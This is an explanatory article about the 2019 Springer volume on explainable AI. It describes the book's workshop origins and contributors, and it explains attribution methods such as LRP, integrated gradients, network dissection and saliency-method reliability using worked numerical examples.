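# Explainable AI: Interpreting, Explaining and Visualizing Deep Learning (Springer, 2019)

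## Where did the book come from, and who wrote it?

*Explainable AI: Interpreting, Explaining and Visualizing Deep Learning* is a collection of 22 chapters by different researchers on explainable AI (XAI), the study of methods that show people what an AI model has learned or why it gave a particular output. The chapters focus on neural networks. Wojciech Samek, Grégoire Montavon, Andrea Vedaldi, Lars Kai Hansen and Klaus-Robert Müller edited the book. Springer published it as volume 11700 of Lecture Notes in Computer Science, a long-running series of proceedings and edited books. The 439-page print edition came out on 30 August 2019, and the e-book followed on 10 September.

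### Black boxes, and two questions to ask of them

A neural network is a chain of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a non-linear function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. Training adjusts the weights, often millions of them, until the outputs fit a set of examples. Deep learning uses networks with many layers.

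Deep networks are called black boxes because, even though anyone who has the model can read every weight, almost nothing in the weights explains why a photograph was classified as "horse". In a linear model, which computes a score f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, the product wᵢxᵢ is exactly what feature i added to the score. In a deep network, the effect of one pixel depends on the values of the others through many non-linear layers, so no single weight represents it. Samek and Müller (2019), in the book's opening chapter, *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, attribute the name to this "nested non-linear structure". In their view, it also explains why linear models dominated the sciences for so long, since researchers there often care more about finding the pattern than about making predictions.

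The usual way to show which parts of a photograph led such a network to label it "horse" is an attribution, which gives each input feature, such as a pixel or a word, a score for its part in one prediction. A heatmap shows these scores laid over the input, and methods that produce heatmaps for images are also called saliency methods. Three of the book's editors helped develop one attribution method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score backwards through the network.

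One can also ask what a unit in the model has learned to detect across all images. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) describe a way to do this in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, chapter 4 of the book, drawing on neuroscience. In the 1950s Hubel and Wiesel showed a cat different images while recording cells in its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for edges at a certain orientation. Activation maximisation applies this idea to networks, but it builds the image instead of looking for one. The researcher starts with random pixels, computes which small change to each would raise the unit's activation, makes the change and repeats, while the network's weights stay fixed. In symbols, the search is for x* = argmax a(x), where a(x) is the unit's activation for the image x. Looking through real photographs would be simpler, but if a unit responds to a photograph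 of a bird on a branch, the researcher can't tell from the photograph whether the bird or the branch caused the response. Without further constraints, the search tends to end in noise. On CaffeNet, an image classifier, it produced a pattern that the network labelled "bell pepper" but that no person would recognise as one.

The terms for these two questions are not settled, even within the book. In the third chapter, *Interpretability in intelligent systems*, Hansen and Rieger quote a 2018 tutorial by Montavon, Samek and Müller that reserves "interpreting" for the concepts a model has learned and "explaining" for its decisions. The headings of the book's second and third parts follow that usage. But Hansen and Rieger also note that authors often use the words interchangeably, and they adopt another review's distinction, in which explainability is the broader term and also requires an explanation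 to be complete enough for an audit.

### From a workshop in Long Beach to a Springer volume

The book grew out of a one-day workshop, "Interpreting, Explaining and Visualizing Deep Learning – Now what?", on 9 December 2017 in Long Beach, California. It was part of NIPS (now NeurIPS), one of the main yearly conferences on machine learning. The workshop's five organisers later edited the book.

By 2017 researchers had many techniques for looking inside neural networks and had already held several workshops about them. That year NeurIPS hosted another, *Interpreting, Explaining and Visualizing Deep Learning*, whose full title ended with "Now what?" In the abstract, the organisers conceded that the theoretical foundations still needed investigation and that the methods had yet to prove useful in practice. By "Now what?" they meant what people could do with these methods. They presented this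 focus on applications as the difference between their workshop and earlier ones, and they gave the morning to foundations and the afternoon to applications.

In the call for papers, they also promised that Springer would publish a book of selected accepted papers and invited contributions. Authors had until 1 November 2017 to submit up to eight pages and were due to hear back on 10 November.

The organisers accepted sixteen papers, and four of these reappear as chapters. "The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods", by Pieter-Jan Kindermans and colleagues, kept its title. Marco Ancona and colleagues shortened theirs to "Gradient-Based Attribution Methods", and Bolei Zhou and colleagues slightly changed the title of their paper, which compares networks by "network dissection". Pamela Douglas and Ariana Anderson gave the new title "Feature Fallacy" to their paper on the pitfalls of interpreting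 the weights of brain-scan models. Four of the seven invited speakers are also chapter authors: Anh Nguyen, Been Kim, Honglak Lee and Sepp Hochreiter.

Eighteen of the 22 chapters have at least one author who organised the workshop, gave an invited talk or contributed to an accepted paper. These include the organisers' own chapters and one on software by Maximilian Alber, a co-author of the Kindermans paper. One of the four exceptions, chapter 2, extends Adrian Weller's *Challenges for Transparency* (2017), a paper for a different workshop, in Sydney. Fraunhofer, the German research organisation where Samek works, catalogues the book's preface, by Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2019), under the Long Beach workshop. But 12 of the 16 accepted papers did not become chapters, so the book is closer to a collection commissioned from people connected to the workshop than to its proceedings.

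dblp's *Explainable AI 2019* (2019), the book's entry in an online bibliography of computer science, shows the division into six parts. The chapter titles below are shortened.

| Part | Chapters |
|---|---|
| I. Towards AI Transparency | 1 Towards explainable AI; 2 Transparency; 3 Interpretability in intelligent systems |
| II. Methods for Interpreting AI Systems | 4 Feature visualisation; 5 Text-to-image synthesis; 6 Discrete representation learning; 7 Reverse-engineering black-box networks |
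| III. Explaining the Decisions of AI Systems | 8 Attributing network predictions; 9 Gradient-based attribution; 10 LRP; 11 Explaining LSTMs (networks for sequences) |
| IV. Evaluating Interpretability and Explanations | 12 Network dissection; 13 Gradient-based against propagation-based explanations; 14 Unreliability of saliency methods |
| V. Applications of Explainable AI | 15 Autonomous driving; 16 Video; 17 Quantum chemistry; 18 Drug discovery; 19 Hydrology; 20 Weights of brain-scan models; 21 Neural decoding |
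| VI. Software for Explainable AI | 22 Software for explanation methods |

Part V is the longest, with seven chapters and about 110 pages, which fits the workshop's question, "now what?". The organisers' abstract had named two sensitive uses, medical diagnosis and self-driving cars. Only self-driving cars got a chapter, although the chapters on drug discovery and brain imaging cover topics close to diagnosis.

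### The contributors and their funding

Samek worked at the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute in Berlin, Montavon and Müller at the Technical University of Berlin, Vedaldi at Oxford, and Hansen at the Technical University of Denmark. The editors wrote or co-wrote eight chapters (1, 3, 8, 10, 11, 13, 16 and 17), and Müller contributed to five of these. The three Berlin editors present layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in chapter 10, and Montavon alone wrote the chapter that compares it with gradient-based methods, which is a reason for caution where the comparison favours LRP.

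Hochreiter's group in Linz, Austria, formed a second cluster. It helped write chapters 11, 15, 18 and 19, working with the Berlin researchers on chapter 11. Weller worked at Cambridge and the Alan Turing Institute in London. Based on these affiliations, at least twelve of the 22 chapters have an author who worked in Europe: the editors' eight, Weller's, and the three that the Linz group helped write without the Berlin researchers. Chapter 4 has none, since Nguyen and colleagues worked at Auburn University, the University of Wyoming and Uber AI Labs.

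In chapter 1, Samek and Müller thank the German research ministry for support through the Berlin Big Data Centre, the Berlin Center for Machine Learning and a project named TraMeExCo. They also acknowledge support from the German Research Foundation and a Korean government programme. Müller held a second post at Korea University.

The two Berlin centres that supported chapter 1 later merged into the Berlin Institute for the Foundations of Learning and Data (BIFOLD), which the chapter's acknowledgements do not list as a funder. BIFOLD dates the merger to 2019, but in January 2020 Fraunhofer FOKUS's *New AI institute BIFOLD* (2020) described it as still to come, with Müller as a director. Both authors now belong to BIFOLD, whose *Wojciech Samek and Klaus-Robert Mueller Published new book on XAI* calls Samek one of the institute's researchers and Müller its co-director.

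### Why explain at all? The arguments of Part I

For Samek and Müller the need for explanations grows with the cost of a mistake. Nobody much minds if a phone camera misses a face, but a wrong decision in a hospital, a car or a trading system can cost lives or a great deal of money. They give four reasons for wanting explanations:

- Explanations can expose a Clever Hans predictor, a model that gives right answers by relying on an accidental cue in the data.
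- A doctor or an engineer can use them to check a decision before trusting it.
- They can bring new knowledge out of the model.
- The law may require them.

Samek and Müller argue that explanations can lead to new knowledge, and they use AlphaGo as an example. In the second game of its match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, the program played a move that an expert called "not a human move", and it went on to win. The move came with no explanation, and its purpose became clear only as the game continued. Samek and Müller hope that explanations will reveal such discoveries in drug development or materials science, where there is no later play to make them clear.

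They also sort explanations into four kinds, by what they explain. An image of a typical car, made by activation maximisation, explains a representation inside the model. A heatmap explains one prediction. Researchers can group many heatmaps into clusters to see the distinct strategies the model uses across a whole dataset. A method that picks out representative training examples shows how the data shaped the model.

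Which kind of explanation is useful depends on who is asking. A patient may want to know only that their blood sugar is too high, the doctor needs to know about the unusual relation between several blood values, and a hospital or regulator will care more about patterns across many patients. It also depends on the question, since "why is this a car?" and "why is this a car and not a truck?" call for different answers.

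Samek and Müller acknowledge that a heatmap does not show whether two features matter separately or only in combination. It marks pixels rather than objects or ideas, so a person still has to interpret it and may get it wrong. They also acknowledge that the field had no agreed definition of an explanation.

Weller argues that transparency is often valuable but not always good. Much depends on whether the people who receive an explanation are also the ones who benefit from it. Of Weller's eight types of transparency, six broadly serve society as long as the explanations are faithful. These include explanations that help a developer debug a system, an applicant challenge a refusal of credit, or an expert audit a crash. The other two types benefit the company that deploys the system, which offers explanations to keep users comfortable or to lead them to an action such as a purchase.

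Weller's discussion of comfort draws on a 1978 experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues, in which researchers tried to jump the queue at a busy library copying machine. They succeeded in 60% of attempts when they gave no reason, 94% when they gave a real reason, that they were in a rush, and 93% when they gave an empty one, "because I have to make copies". A company might soothe its users with similarly empty explanations. In chapter 1, Samek and Müller write that patients without medical knowledge usually feel better for an explanation even if it does not help them to verify the decision. They count this in favour of explanations, but Weller's evidence makes it a reason for care, because an empty explanation might produce the same feeling.

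True information can do harm as well, even when everyone receives it. Weller's example is Braess' paradox. Six cars drive from one town to another, three on each of two routes. Each route has a narrow road, where the delay is 10 times the number of cars, and a long road, where it is 50 plus the number of cars. Every trip takes 10·3 + 3 + 50 = 83 units of time. The drivers then learn of a short link between the routes, with a delay of 10 plus the number of cars, which lets them take both narrow roads and skip the long ones. The first driver to try it takes 30 + 11 + 40 = 81. Others follow until two cars use each of the three paths and every trip takes 10·4 + 2 + 50 = 92, so all the drivers are worse off than when nobody knew of the link, even though each chose sensibly.

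Weller takes such cases from psychology, economics and simulations of evolution, and none involves explaining a neural network. They show that openness can backfire when people's interests conflict, but not how often a heatmap would backfire. Weller's remarks on self-driving cars are more relevant to the field. In that case transparency is a means to safety, and if a car passes demanding tests and hardly ever crashes, it may make sense to put it on the road without fully understanding how it works. Samek and Müller, by contrast, think it even more critical that people can follow a system's reasoning when it decides by itself.

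Hansen and Rieger argue that explainable AI is older than deep learning. Their main examples are expert systems, programs that reason with explicit rules. Stanford's MYCIN, which helped doctors choose antimicrobial drugs, had about 200 rules in 1975 and 500 by 1983. Its developers thought it obvious that doctors would accept such a program only with convincing explanations, so they had it translate its rules into ordinary language and answer "why" and "how" questions. Such explanations were faithful but often hard to follow. The designers of a later system, XPLAIN, also recorded the knowledge behind the rules and sometimes let the program tell "white lies" to make learning easier.

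A 1993 review of the field listed five demands on an explanation: it should be true to what the system does, be understandable to the user, be sufficient to justify the decision, not take too much work to build, and not slow the system down. Hansen and Rieger find that the computer scientist Zachary Lipton drew up a closely related list in 2016 without knowing of the earlier one. They also apply the 1993 demands to newer tools, and they judge LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting simple models to many random variations of the input, to be slow.

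MYCIN's developers had rules to translate, but a neural network has none, so the older field's questions are more useful than its answers. Attempts to convert networks into decision trees had difficulties because large trees are also hard to read. Hansen and Rieger do find an existing technique in brain imaging. Researchers there split their data, computed a map of important regions from each half, and used the differences to measure how much chance affected the result. Dividing a heatmap by its standard deviation over many such splits fades the parts most affected by noise.

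## How do the book's methods explain a neural network?

### Drawing what a unit responds to

Unconstrained activation maximisation tends to produce noise because natural photographs are a tiny fraction of all possible images and many of the others also excite the unit. In chapter 4, Nguyen and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty R(x) from the unit's activation a(x) and search for x* = argmax [a(x) − R(x)]. The penalty grows as the image looks less natural. The simplest penalties punish extreme pixel values or sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. They produce recognisable shapes, but often with odd colours and scattered fragments. A generator G, a second network that turns a short code z into a picture, gives more lifelike results. The search then runs over codes, z* = argmax [a(G(z)) − λ‖z‖²], where λ sets the weight of the penalty, and nearly every candidate looks realistic.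 However, a viewer can no longer be sure which details are needed to excite the unit and which the generator supplied.

This search is awkward for language models because words, unlike pixels, can't change in small steps. In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) returned to real examples. They adapted LRP to transformers, the networks behind today's language models, and used it to label single neurons. They collected the Wikipedia sentences that activated a neuron most. Any word in a sentence could be the cause, so they also computed which words accounted for the activation. One neuron in layer 17 of the small model Phi-1.5 responded to mentions of cold. When they switched it off and amplified a neuron for sweets, the model placed ice bears in a candy store instead of the Arctic. Their software library, LXT, supports both steps for neurons and for the features that a sparse autoencoder,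 a separate network, extracts from a model.

Three other chapters cover different ways to interpret models. In chapter 5, Hong and colleagues make a text-to-image generator easier to follow by having it lay out boxes and outlines for objects before it draws them. In chapter 6, Hu and colleagues train networks without labels to turn each input into a discrete code, such as a cluster number, which is easier to inspect than a long list of decimals. In chapter 7, Oh and colleagues infer details of a network's design and training by querying it and examining its outputs, and they warn that knowing these details makes the network easier to attack.

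### Erasing parts of the input

To explain a single prediction, Fong and Vedaldi erase parts of the image and measure the effect on the output. Their method, the subject of chapter 8, uses a mask m with a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel: 1 keeps the pixel and 0 replaces it, for instance with a blurred version. They search for

m* = argmin [f(Φ(x, m)) + λ Σᵢ (1 − mᵢ)],

where Φ(x, m) is the partly erased image and f is the network's score for the class. The sum charges for every erased pixel, so the search settles on a small region whose loss lowers the score a great deal. As with activation maximisation, an unconstrained search can exploit quirks of the network, here with specks that no person would call evidence, and Fong and Vedaldi therefore also favour smooth masks.

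A single neuron, f(x₁, x₂) = max(0, 3x₁ − x₂), is enough to compare the book's methods. At the input (1, 1), its output is 2. Setting x₁ to zero lowers the output to 0, while setting x₂ to zero raises it to 3, so a mask meant to lower the output would erase only x₁. If each input's score is how much the output drops when that input is set to zero, the scores are 2 and −1, which add up to 1 rather than to the output of 2.

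Erasure treats the network as a black box, but it takes a lot of computing time because each trial requires a new run. Achtibat and colleagues tested KernelSHAP, which estimates a feature's effect by removing many combinations of features, on an image model but left it out for large language models because of the computation required. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses erasure as a benchmark for methods that need less computation, judging them by how closely their scores match the change in output when one word at a time is removed.

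### Following the gradient

The gradient shows how much the output would change if each input changed slightly, and one backward pass through the network computes it for all inputs at once. Ancona and colleagues compare the attribution methods that build on it in chapter 9. Gradient times input multiplies this sensitivity by the size of the feature:

Rᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ.

The formula is exact for a linear model without a constant term, but it can fail where a response has levelled off. The function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the output is 1 and the gradient is zero, so gradient times input gives the only feature no credit at all. Integrated gradients avoids this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline x′, such as a black image, to the actual input:

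Rᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

With a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the score is 2 × ½ = 1, the full output. In general, the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′). A program approximates the integral by computing gradients at many points, which takes much more computation than a single gradient. The user also has to choose a baseline. For the example neuron, with (0, 0) as the baseline, both formulas give (3, −1).

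In deep networks, gradients can vary erratically between nearby inputs, and averaging them only partly helps. Achtibat and colleagues tested each method by removing the words it ranked highest, then separately those it ranked lowest, and measuring the difference between the two effects on the model's confidence. For Llama 2 predicting words in Wikipedia articles, gradient times input scored 0.18, integrated gradients 4.05 and their AttnLRP 10.93. Researchers still work on integrated gradients, and *LIG* (2026) applies it layer by layer inside transformers.

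### Sharing out the output, layer by layer

LRP replaces one calculation across the whole network with many small ones. It starts with the output score and divides it among the neurons of the layer below, then divides each neuron's share again until it reaches the input. Montavon and his co-authors write the general rule in chapter 10 as

Rⱼ = Σₖ [aⱼ·ρ(wⱼₖ) / (ε + Σⱼ aⱼ·ρ(wⱼₖ))] · Rₖ.

Here aⱼ is the activation of a lower neuron j, wⱼₖ is the weight of its connection to an upper neuron k, and Rₖ is the relevance that k has received. The numerator is j's contribution to k and the denominator is the sum of the contributions from all lower neurons, so the fraction is j's share. When the shares add up to one, the total relevance is the same in every layer, a property called conservation. In practice, some relevance goes to ε and to the biases, the constants that neurons add to their sums.

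The LRP variants differ in ρ and ε. LRP-0 leaves the weights unchanged and sets ε to zero. LRP-ε adds a small stabiliser, ε, to the denominator, and LRP-γ boosts positive weights with ρ(w) = w + γ·max(0, w). The example neuron has no bias, and its inputs contribute 3 and −1.

| Method | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| LRP-0 | 3 | −1 | 2 |
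| LRP-γ, γ = 1 | 2.4 | −0.4 | 2 |
| LRP-ε, ε = 0.5 | 2.4 | −0.8 | 1.6 |

For an entire network whose only non-linear function is the ReLU, max(0, z), LRP-0 gives the same explanation as gradient times input. Noise in the gradient therefore also affects LRP-0's explanation.

LRP-γ doubles the positive weight, so the contributions become 6 and −1 and their sum becomes 5. The shares of the output are 6/5 × 2 = 2.4 and −1/5 × 2 = −0.4. Both scores shrink, the negative one by 60% and the positive one by only 20%. With a very large γ, the scores approach 2 and 0. The rule prevents large, offsetting positive and negative scores from building up, but it understates the evidence against the prediction.

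LRP-ε divides by 2.5 instead of 2, which shrinks both scores by a fifth and leaves 0.4 of the output unassigned. Scores shrink much more where contributions nearly cancel. If the contributions were 3 and −2.9, with an output of 0.1, the same ε would shrink the scores to 0.5 and about −0.48. This suits a noisy network, since LRP-ε reduces the influence of neurons with weak or contradictory evidence and keeps the clearer ones.

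Chapter 10 recommends LRP-0 for the upper layers (near the output), LRP-ε for the middle layers and LRP-γ for the lower layers. Samek, Arras and colleagues give the reasons in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, a later chapter for another book. Few steps separate the upper layers from the output, so the gradient there is still reliable. In the stacked lower layers of an image network, the effect of a single pixel is hard to isolate, so it is more practical to credit pixels in groups. The first layer needs its own rule because pixel values can be negative.

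Work on transformers has confirmed only part of this advice. Achtibat and colleagues use LRP-ε on the linear layers of language models, where they saw little noise. For image transformers, they use LRP-γ on those layers instead, which raised the score of an earlier LRP variant from 2.53 to 6.06 on their removal test. They report that γ still needs careful tuning.

### The argument from Taylor expansion

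These rules began as heuristics, and deep Taylor decomposition interprets them mathematically. A Taylor expansion approximates a function near a reference point x̃ by its value there plus a term (xⱼ − x̃ⱼ)·∂f/∂xⱼ for each input, which can serve as that input's score. A single expansion of a whole deep network works badly because good reference points are hard to find and the gradients are noisy. Deep Taylor decomposition instead expands the relevance of each neuron in terms of the layer just below.

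For the example neuron, each LRP rule corresponds to a different reference point:

- LRP-0 uses the origin, the limit of points ever closer to it. The terms are 3 × (1 − 0) = 3 and −1 × (1 − 0) = −1.
- LRP-ε uses (0.2, 0.2), which gives 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 and −0.8. The neuron's output at that point is 0.4, exactly the amount that LRP-ε leaves unassigned.
- LRP-γ uses (0.2, 0.6), where the output just reaches zero, so nothing is missing. Its terms are 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 and −1 × 0.4 = −0.4.

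LRP-ε and LRP-γ use reference points that are closer to the actual input than the origin is. Samek and colleagues attribute the two rules' cleaner heatmaps to this, since a nearby point gives a more relevant comparison.

The argument depends on the assumption that a neuron's relevance is its activation times a factor that stays roughly constant when the layer below changes a little. Chapter 10 argues that this is plausible because sums over many neurons dilute the changes, but does not prove it. The theory also permits many reference points, so it can justify a rule without showing that the rule is the only right one.

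### Gates in an LSTM

LRP's sharing rule covers only weighted sums, but an LSTM also multiplies neurons by one another. Its memory cell keeps a running total, and gates with values between 0 and 1 control how much enters, stays and leaves. If a gate at 0.5 multiplies a signal of 0.8, LRP needs another rule to divide the relevance of the resulting 0.4 between them. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues, 2019, chapter 11) compares rules that split the relevance equally or in proportion to the two values with a rule called LRP-all, which gives all of it to the signal.

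They justify LRP-all by comparing a gate to a weight, which regulates the flow of information but carries none itself. Deep Taylor decomposition leads to the same rule. In a standard LSTM, the gate is a sigmoid, which never reaches zero, and the signal is a tanh, which can. The nearest point where their product is zero therefore has the same gate value and a signal of zero. Only the signal differs between that point and the actual input, so the gate's term in the Taylor expansion is zero.

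Arras and colleagues then removed up to five words from each of 1,849 film-review sentences, starting with those a method rated most relevant. LRP-all found words that mattered to the LSTM about as well as the method of erasing each word in turn, while the other LRP rules did little better than chance. The researchers also trained tiny LSTMs, with one memory cell and 17 parameters, to add two marked numbers in a sequence. LRP-all assigned 99.95% of the relevance to those two numbers, compared with 54% for the equal split and 18% for the proportional one. For subtraction, only LRP-all and gradient times input gave scores that rose almost exactly in line with the first number and fell almost exactly in line with the second. Some of these researchers had proposed LRP-all, but they also cite a separate study by Poerner and colleagues in which it did well.

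LRP-all gave worse results when the LSTM had more memory cells, possibly because the gates had begun to store information. It also failed on a small game in which a player earns a reward for coins only after picking up a moneybag. Arras and colleagues used a simplified LSTM to predict the final reward, and in this network the moneybag opened the gate to a coin counter. LRP-all gave the moneybag no relevance, even though no coins count without it. The equal and proportional splits both detected it.

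### From gates to attention

Transformers have largely replaced LSTMs in language processing, but they raise the same problem, because an attention layer multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. Each word's new representation is a weighted sum of "value" vectors from the words in the text, and the model computes both the values and the attention weights from that text. In *XAI for Transformers* (2022), Ali and colleagues treat the attention weights as constants and send all relevance through the values. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) points out that this is the LRP-all rule of chapter 11.

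AttnLRP divides the relevance equally between weights and values, much like the equal split that failed on standard LSTMs. A word that matters mainly because it affects the attention weights can then receive credit, as the moneybag did. AttnLRP also needs a rule for the softmax, which turns raw scores into attention weights. When all N inputs are zero, a softmax still outputs 1/N for each, so Achtibat and colleagues let a hidden bias absorb some relevance and give up strict conservation at that step. For the layers that rescale activations, they keep Ali's solution, which treats the scaling factor as a constant. A plain Taylor expansion at the input would lose about 99% of the relevance in those layers.

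The evidence does not settle which treatment of attention is better. In 2025 Arras and colleagues had models choose between singular and plural verbs, then checked whether one of the two words or word pieces that each method scored highest belonged to the verb's subject. On the smallest Llama 3 model they tested, AttnLRP succeeded in 88% of cases and the method with constant weights in 69%. On the small GPT-2 model, AttnLRP succeeded in 71% and the method with constant weights in 74%, while a rival method, ALTI-Logit, reached 87%. Arras and colleagues could not explain why the model families differ.

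In one study, You and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, on film reviews and compared each method's scores with the effect of deleting single words. On short reviews, the correlation was 0.52 with constant weights and 0.22 for AttnLRP. On long reviews, the two were almost the same, at 0.26 and 0.25. They also found that the result of equal splitting depends on the order of multiplication. For 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, multiplying the first pair first gives relevances of 6, 6 and 12, while starting with the last pair gives 12, 6 and 6. They suggest passing relevance through larger blocks in one step, but have not yet built such a method. According to *Revisiting LRP*, a 2025 NeurIPS paper, earlier versions of LRP also ignored the part of a transformer that encodes each word's position, which broke conservation.

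Researchers use LRP as a component of other methods. *CRANE* (2026) uses it to find neurons that matter for particular languages in multilingual models. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses AttnLRP's rules to reduce invented content in a model's answers while the model is running.

### Putting the methods into code

In chapter 22, Maximilian Alber shows how to program such methods efficiently and reviews the available software. He was also the lead developer of iNNvestigate, a toolbox that lets users compare many attribution methods on the same network through one interface. Samek and colleagues report that such software can compute hundreds of LRP explanations per second on graphics processors.

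Specialised toolboxes usually replace the backward step of many layers, so new kinds of layer need new code. Arras and colleagues showed in 2025 that LRP and AttnLRP can instead be implemented by altering a few operations so that the outputs stay the same but the gradients change. Multiplying the gradient by the input then gives the LRP scores. To split a product equally, for example, they compute half of it normally and add the other half as a fixed number, which halves the gradient. Their method ran about 1.5 to 2 times as fast as LXT. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses the gradient form of LRP to measure which inputs matter to forecasting models. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) applies LRP to the graph of operations that deep-learning software already records, so that one program can handle many network designs.

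## Can the explanations be trusted, and what did they reveal in practice?

Software can produce a heatmap for any prediction, but researchers cannot check it directly because they do not know how the network reached its decision. They rely instead on indirect tests, and Samek and Müller describe the main ones in chapter 1.

### Indirect tests of a heatmap

The most popular test removes the inputs with the highest scores first and measures how steeply the prediction falls. Samek and Müller concede that this can't be the only test, because a method could search for the inputs whose removal lowers the prediction most. Erasure methods nearly do this, and they report that these methods do worse than LRP on other criteria, although the study they cite is by their own group.

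The pointing game checks whether a heatmap's highest-scored pixel lies on the labelled object. This assumes that the model uses the object. If a classifier recognises boats by the water around them, a heatmap that correctly marks the water fails the test, and one that wrongly marks the boat passes.

Toy tasks, such as the additions in chapter 11, come closer to providing a known correct explanation. A network that correctly adds two marked numbers must be using them, so researchers know that an explanation should assign relevance to those numbers. However, a method that works on a toy network may not work on a large one.

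Axioms are properties that every explanation should have, and researchers can often prove whether a method's explanations have them. In chapter 13, *Gradient-Based Vs. Propagation-Based Explanations*, Montavon (2019) uses axioms to compare the two families of methods. Samek and Müller list several axioms, two of which favour different families when applied to the neuron max(0, 3x₁ − x₂) from the previous section.

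Continuity requires similar explanations for similar inputs. The neuron's output is 0.01 at (1, 2.99) and 0 at (1, 3.01), yet gradient times input jumps from (3, −2.99) to (0, 0). LRP-γ with γ = 1 gives about (0.02, −0.01) at the first point, so its scores approach zero as the output does. But LRP-0 gives the same scores as gradient times input here, so Samek and Müller overgeneralize when they write that LRP avoids such jumps because it does not rely on gradients.

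Implementation invariance requires the same scores for any two networks that compute the same function. Suppose we replace the neuron's weight of 3 on x₁ with weights of 4 and −1 on two intermediate units that each copy x₁. The function and its gradient stay the same, but the LRP-γ scores at (1, 1) change from (2.4, −0.4) to (2.33, −0.33).

### Do single units stand for concepts?

Chapter 12 tests units inside the network instead of heatmaps. Its method, network dissection, measures how well the places where a unit responds match a concept that people have labelled. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, assembled images with labels for 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes. For each unit they mark the area M where its activation is in its top 0.5%, and compare it with the area L that carries a concept's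 label:

IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|.

Both areas are totals over many images. If the score for the best-matching concept exceeds 0.04, the unit counts as a detector of that concept. This threshold is low, since M and L need to share only about 8% of their area when they are equally large.

Human raters judged 194 of the 256 units in the last convolutional (image-filtering) layer of the classifier AlexNet to be interpretable. When they voted on descriptions of those units, 91% of the votes accepted the descriptions people had written and 71% accepted the automatic labels. Zhou and colleagues then mixed the 256 outputs by a random rotation, which keeps all the information but spreads it differently over the units. The units then detected 80% fewer distinct concepts. After the upper layers were retrained, accuracy was 51.7% with the rotation and 51.9% without, so a network can be almost as accurate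 with far fewer recognisable units. The training task also affects which concepts the units detect. A network trained to colour black-and-white photographs had almost no units that detected colour.

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that even in ResNet, the network with the most detectors, only a small fraction of units score above 0.04, and that the best published examples reach about 0.30. A more basic objection is that overlap does not show whether the network uses the unit to recognise the concept; researchers would have to switch the unit off to find out. The same objection applies to activation maximisation, covered in chapter 4. *Network Dissection* (2020), by Bau, Zhou and colleagues, announced updated methods and an investigation of the units' causal role.

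### Moving the zero point

Chapter 14 tests whether attribution methods give the same explanations after a change that doesn't affect a network's output. In the chapter's preprint, *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) add the same constant to every input and create a second network whose first-layer biases cancel the shift. The second network has the same weights as the first and gives the same output for each shifted example as the first gives for the original. Kindermans and colleagues argue that the explanations should therefore match too, a requirement they call input invariance.

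On the example neuron, adding 2 to x₂ moves the input from (1, 1) to (1, 3). A bias of 2 cancels the shift, since 3 − 3 + 2 is still 2.

| Method | Scores before the shift | Scores after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (3, −1) | (3, −1) |
| Gradient times input | (3, −1) | (3, −3) |
| LRP-0 | (3, −1) | (3, −3), with 2 going to the bias |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | (3, −1) | (3, −3) |
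| Integrated gradients, baseline moved to (0, 2) | (3, −1) | (3, −1) |

Kindermans and colleagues found the same pattern in a network that recognised handwritten digits with 98.3% accuracy. When they recoded the pixels from a range of 0 to 1 to a range of −1 to 0, the gradient's heatmaps stayed the same, but those of gradient times input and LRP changed. The heatmaps of integrated gradients changed when the baseline was all zeros but not when it was a black image. They then designed a shift in the shape of a hand-drawn cat, and the cat appeared in the explanation of a digit. Of the attribution methods in that experiment, only PatternAttribution, which takes its reference point from correlations in the training data, resisted this manipulation.

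One reply is that an attribution is always relative to a reference point. Gradient times input and LRP-0 implicitly compare the input with zero, which represents a different image once the data are shifted. Moving the reference point along with the data, as in the last row of the table, restores the original explanation. This answers the objection that the methods are inconsistent, but users still have to know which reference point is meaningful. Kindermans and colleagues note that a person would notice a stray cat in a picture but might miss a similar distortion in an explanation for audio or text.

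### Clever Hans and other artefacts

Around 1900 a horse named Clever Hans seemed able to count because it got about 90% of the answers right by taking cues from the questioner's reactions. Samek and Müller's main example of a Clever Hans predictor also involves horses. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared a deep network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of image model, on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard set of 9,963 photographs. Both recognised horses with high accuracy. LRP's heatmaps for the deep network marked the horse and rider, but those for the older model centred on the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright mark.

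Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed the suspicion by editing the pictures. Cutting the mark out made the older model's evidence for "horse" much weaker but barely changed the deep network's output. When they pasted the mark onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the older model's classification changed from "car" to "horse".

Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) clusters the heatmaps for a whole class, because nobody can study thousands of them one by one. For horses, it found four clusters: a horse with its rider, the copyright mark in upright photographs, the mark in wide photographs, and hurdles or other riding scenery.

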